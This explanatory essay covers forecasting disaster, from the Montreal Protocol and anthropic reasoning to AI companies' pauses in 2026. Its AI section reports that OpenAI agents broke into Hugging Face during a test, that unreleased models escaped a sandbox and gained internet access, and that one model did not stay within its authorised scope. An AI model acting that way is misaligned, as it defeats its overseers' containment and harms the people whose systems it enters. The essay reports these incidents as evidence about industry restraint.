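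The simulation's least realistic feature is that people keep expanding production of the chemicals for decades, even as they burn in the sun. Without the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments would very probably have signed another agreement later, so the difference between the simulated world and ours exaggerates what the protocol achieved. It still shows how much damage the chemicals could have done. Richard Stolarski, one of the modellers, told NASA Earth Observatory that he had not expected the protocol to work as well as it did.

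When people act on a warning and the disaster doesn't happen, the outcome is weak evidence about the model behind the warning. Suppose someone in 1987 thought it equally likely that the ozone models were right and that CFCs were harmless. They would expect the ozone layer to survive in either case, because the Montreal Protocol would protect it if the models were right, and it would not need protection if CFCs were harmless. Its survival should therefore not change how likely they think each view is.

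Other observations did separate the two views. In 1987 researchers flew instruments into the ozone hole over Antarctica and found that ozone dropped sharply where a reactive form of chlorine rose. The theory was right about the cause, but the forecasts had been too optimistic. By 1984 an official American review expected CFCs to destroy only a few per cent of the world's ozone in the long run. The following year, British scientists reported that springtime ozone above their Antarctic station had fallen by more than a third.

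A fair test therefore runs the model with the emissions that actually occurred and compares the result with measurements. For ozone, anyone can look up how much CFC the world produced. Backtests of World3 are harder to interpret, partly because its critics and defenders cannot agree on what would count as a change of policy.

This reasoning does not excuse every failed prediction. Someone who claims that a warning prevented a disaster should be able to name who acted on it and show that their actions reduced the cause. Kennedy's warning only partly meets this standard. Governments did negotiate a treaty and press their allies not to acquire nuclear weapons, but some of the states he had in mind might have decided against an expensive bomb anyway. His forecast was also conditional on those efforts failing, so the count of nine nuclear states does not prove him wrong.

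A forecast can also bring on what it warns about. In the late 1950s American officials predicted a "missile gap" in which the Soviet Union would soon have hundreds of long-range missiles, and the United States expanded its own programme. Satellite photographs then showed only a handful of Soviet missiles, but the American expansion continued and the Soviet Union later built up its forces in turn. Whether a warning leads to restraint or to a race may depend on who is seen as the danger. Unlike CFCs, which threatened everyone, the missile gap seemed to threaten only one side, which could close it by building more missiles.

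### Predicting from past collapses

Some researchers ask how long things of a certain kind usually last, without examining particular dangers. The astrophysicist J. R. Gott reasoned that if we see something at a random moment in its life, there is a 95 per cent chance that it is between 2.5 and 97.5 per cent of the way through, which would make its future between 1/39 and 39 times as long as its past. This gives the human species, which is about 200,000 years old, between 5,100 and 7.8 million more years, and a 250-year-old state between 6 and 9,750. Roman objects that ranges this wide are uninformative, and that rapid changes in population and technology make it doubtful that we live at a random moment.

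Records of real states are more informative. In *The vulnerability of aging states* (2023), Marten Scheffer and colleagues examined hundreds of premodern states using survival analysis, a method medical researchers use to study the risk of death. The risk that a state would end rose steeply over roughly its first two centuries and then levelled off. This contradicts "Lindy's law", a rule of thumb Roman also discusses, according to which the longer something has lasted, the longer it is likely to continue. The researchers suggest that states may lose resilience through environmental damage, growing inequality or institutions that enrich the few.

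The end of a state is often much less severe than a collapse. A dynasty may fall or a neighbour may conquer the territory while farmers, towns and officials carry on much as before. The average yearly risk of a state ending also can't identify the year in which it will end. A state with an average risk of 0.5 per cent a year, if that risk were constant, would have about a 39 per cent chance of ending within a century, but the average doesn't show whether some decades were more dangerous than others.

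In a 2010 letter to *Nature*, Peter Turchin, who moved from biology to the mathematical study of history, predicted growing political instability in the United States and western Europe over the next ten years. His model combined falling living standards, competition among too many would-be members of the elite, and the weakness of the state. In 2020 he and Andrey Korotayev compared the forecast with a database of political events and found that demonstrations and riots had increased dramatically in the United States, Britain and several other western European countries.

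Turchin's forecast of rising unrest has a better record than most social forecasts, because he published it in advance and got the direction right. It is weaker evidence for his explanation, because he helped to grade the forecast himself and protest also increased in many countries for which he had made no prediction. If unrest had a 50 per cent chance of rising in the forecast decade anyway, and his theory raised the chance to 80 per cent, then someone who gave the theory a 50 per cent chance of being right should now give it about 62 per cent. He also sees a 50-year cycle in American violence, but that cycle rests on three peaks, around 1870, 1920 and 1970, and there was none around 1820.

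Critics also distrust the data behind this kind of history. In 2021 Turchin and his co-authors retracted a prominent paper on religion and the growth of societies after other researchers showed that the result depended on how they had treated gaps in the records. Roman objects to theories of class conflict in general, because tension between elites and everyone else is always present and so explains little about a collapse. Turchin would answer that he measures how strong the tension is, but riots still fall far short of the collapse of a society.

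Another objection is that no past society faced a comparable technology. This is a good reason not to apply a hazard rate from ancient empires to a world with advanced AI, but a lack of precedents doesn't make the new technology safe. The objection also applies less to how people respond than to what the technology can do, since governments were hiding weapons programmes and breaking agreements long before computers existed.

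### The histories nobody is left to write

Observers can only look back on a history they survived. Nick Bostrom, Milan Ćirković and Anders Sandberg called the resulting bias the "anthropic shadow" in 2010. It may make humanity's record of survival look more reassuring than it is.

Suppose a nuclear war would kill everyone. Anyone alive to look at the record must then see 80 years without one, whether the hazard was 5 per cent a year or 0.1 per cent. On this view, they can learn almost nothing about the hazard from the record. Normally, 80 years without a nuclear war would be very strong evidence for the lower hazard, because the chance of getting through them would be 92 per cent at the lower hazard and less than 2 per cent at the higher one.

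Philosophers dispute this conclusion. John Leslie imagined a prisoner who faces a firing squad and finds that every marksman has missed. The prisoner could not have lived to observe any other outcome, but would still be right to suspect that they missed on purpose. Similarly, our survival might be evidence that the hazard was low. Whether it is depends on how people should reason about their own existence, and philosophers do not agree on that.

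Survivorship bias is much weaker for collapse than for extinction. Even the worst case in the nuclear famine study would leave more than two billion people alive, and they would know there had been a war. The absence of a worldwide collapse so far is therefore fairly ordinary evidence about the risk, although modern weapons have existed for only a few generations. Near misses are also useful evidence, because an accident that almost started a war leaves its witnesses alive.

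A milder version of the bias affects the list of cases above. If restraint had failed completely with nuclear weapons, fewer historians might be alive to compare that case with ozone. The surviving record therefore probably makes restraint look somewhat more dependable than it is.

### The AI companies in 2026

The race to build advanced AI has few leading actors, which makes restraint easier, but it promises a huge private gain, and experts disagree about the harm. Outsiders can see little of what a company trains internally, so in visibility the race looks more like biological weapons than like CFCs. Rodriguez (2026) argues in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* that today's models could still transform science and medicine, which suggests that existing AI may be a partial substitute for stronger AI. But it can't substitute for a lead over rivals.

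The companies' rules already allowed for rivals who would not stop. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors. In 2025 OpenAI had written that it might relax its safety requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable protection, as Rodriguez also reports.

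In July, 1,386 people at leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing everyone down together, but did not ask their employers to stop.

That month, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI had paused its most advanced training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. On 12 September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed that the whole industry slow down. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the four biggest AI companies had endorsed a slower pace within nine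 hours.

The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* sets out Amodei's three-step plan. Each company would give outside evaluators nearly the same access as employees. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and finally their governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian states. Some coordination between competitors would need government support to be legal.

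That support did not come. President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and the Chinese state newspaper Global Times called the plan an attempt to hold China back (Alberto, *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*). Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, add that Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares to the public, though OpenAI had postponed its sale.

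The companies did hold some things back on their own:

| Company | What it held back | Reason | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Its most advanced training | A model had escaped its sandbox | A few weeks |
| OpenAI, September | Training and internal use of its most capable models | A model had gained limited internet access | 11 days |
| OpenAI, September | Planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | It did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in tests | No new date given at the time |
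| Anthropic, November | First stage of training its next model | A higher standard of safety, with no incident | At least six weeks |

The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* gives the length of the September pause. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) covers the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra, and ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) gives the details of Anthropic's delay.

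On 29 September Trump and six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. The vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026). A few days later Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force", according to *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026).

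Officials and companies did not agree on dates until 3 December. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists the milestones: an internal safety team and an external auditor by the end of December, and minimum standards for internal controls by the end of January 2027. None of them limits how fast a company may advance.

### Whether the rivals would stop

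These events count against the simplest model of a race, in which no company ever gives anything up. OpenAI says in *People must remain in control of the future* that its September pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic moved more than 100 additional employees to safety work. A simulation in which companies always develop AI at full speed, whatever they learn, would have failed to predict these decisions in 2026.

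OpenAI's pauses followed incidents in its own systems. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI blocked internet access, had AI agents attack its defences, fixed the flaws they found and resumed training on 1 October. A company whose agents break into other people's computers has selfish reasons to stop and repair its defences, such as avoiding lawsuits and keeping customers. Such a pause shows that companies will fix a danger to themselves, but it is weaker evidence that they would give up a lead to reduce a danger everyone shares.

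Anthropic's delay is better evidence of restraint, because Amodei says no incident prompted it. But the delay is only six weeks, which is between 6 and 12 per cent of the extra year or two that he had argued in September could greatly reduce the risk. METR, which measures AI time horizons, had also estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. A company that works at double speed and stops completely for six weeks still makes about 77 per cent more progress in a year than it did before. Anthropic stopped only one stage of training, so it probably lost less than six weeks' progress.

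Companies also kept releasing models. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, points out that Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's September essay and two more models in November. Google introduced a new model on 18 November, which *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) presents as offering frontier-level intelligence at a lower cost. These releases show that the September endorsements had not stopped the competition. They don't prove that anyone exploited a rival's pause, because companies prepare releases long in advance.

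Outsiders also have trouble checking the pauses. Tech Trenches notes that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date or will see the new one. The blog still argues that something was delayed, because Anthropic mentioned a delay in its share prospectus, where a false statement would carry legal risk. Amodei's proposed evaluators could help, but Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the companies have not given them the full access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets.

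The companies face the same problem with each other. OpenAI says it increasingly makes safety decisions without knowing whether other companies follow comparable standards. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, hidden progress makes restraint harder to sustain, and the Soviet germ programme shows that a determined cheat can stay hidden for a long time. OpenAI has begun publishing a technical measure of its models' progress, hoping that rivals will adopt a shared scale. This makes one company's progress easier to see, but only if others trust the figures.

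Amodei still rejects a full stop as infeasible and undesirable, because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. Like the company leaders' earlier promises to slow down if others did, his position is consistent with both a coordination game and a prisoner's dilemma. Telling the two apart would require seeing what the companies do when a rival verifiably slows down and no accident has forced any of them to. No such slowdown had occurred by early December 2026.
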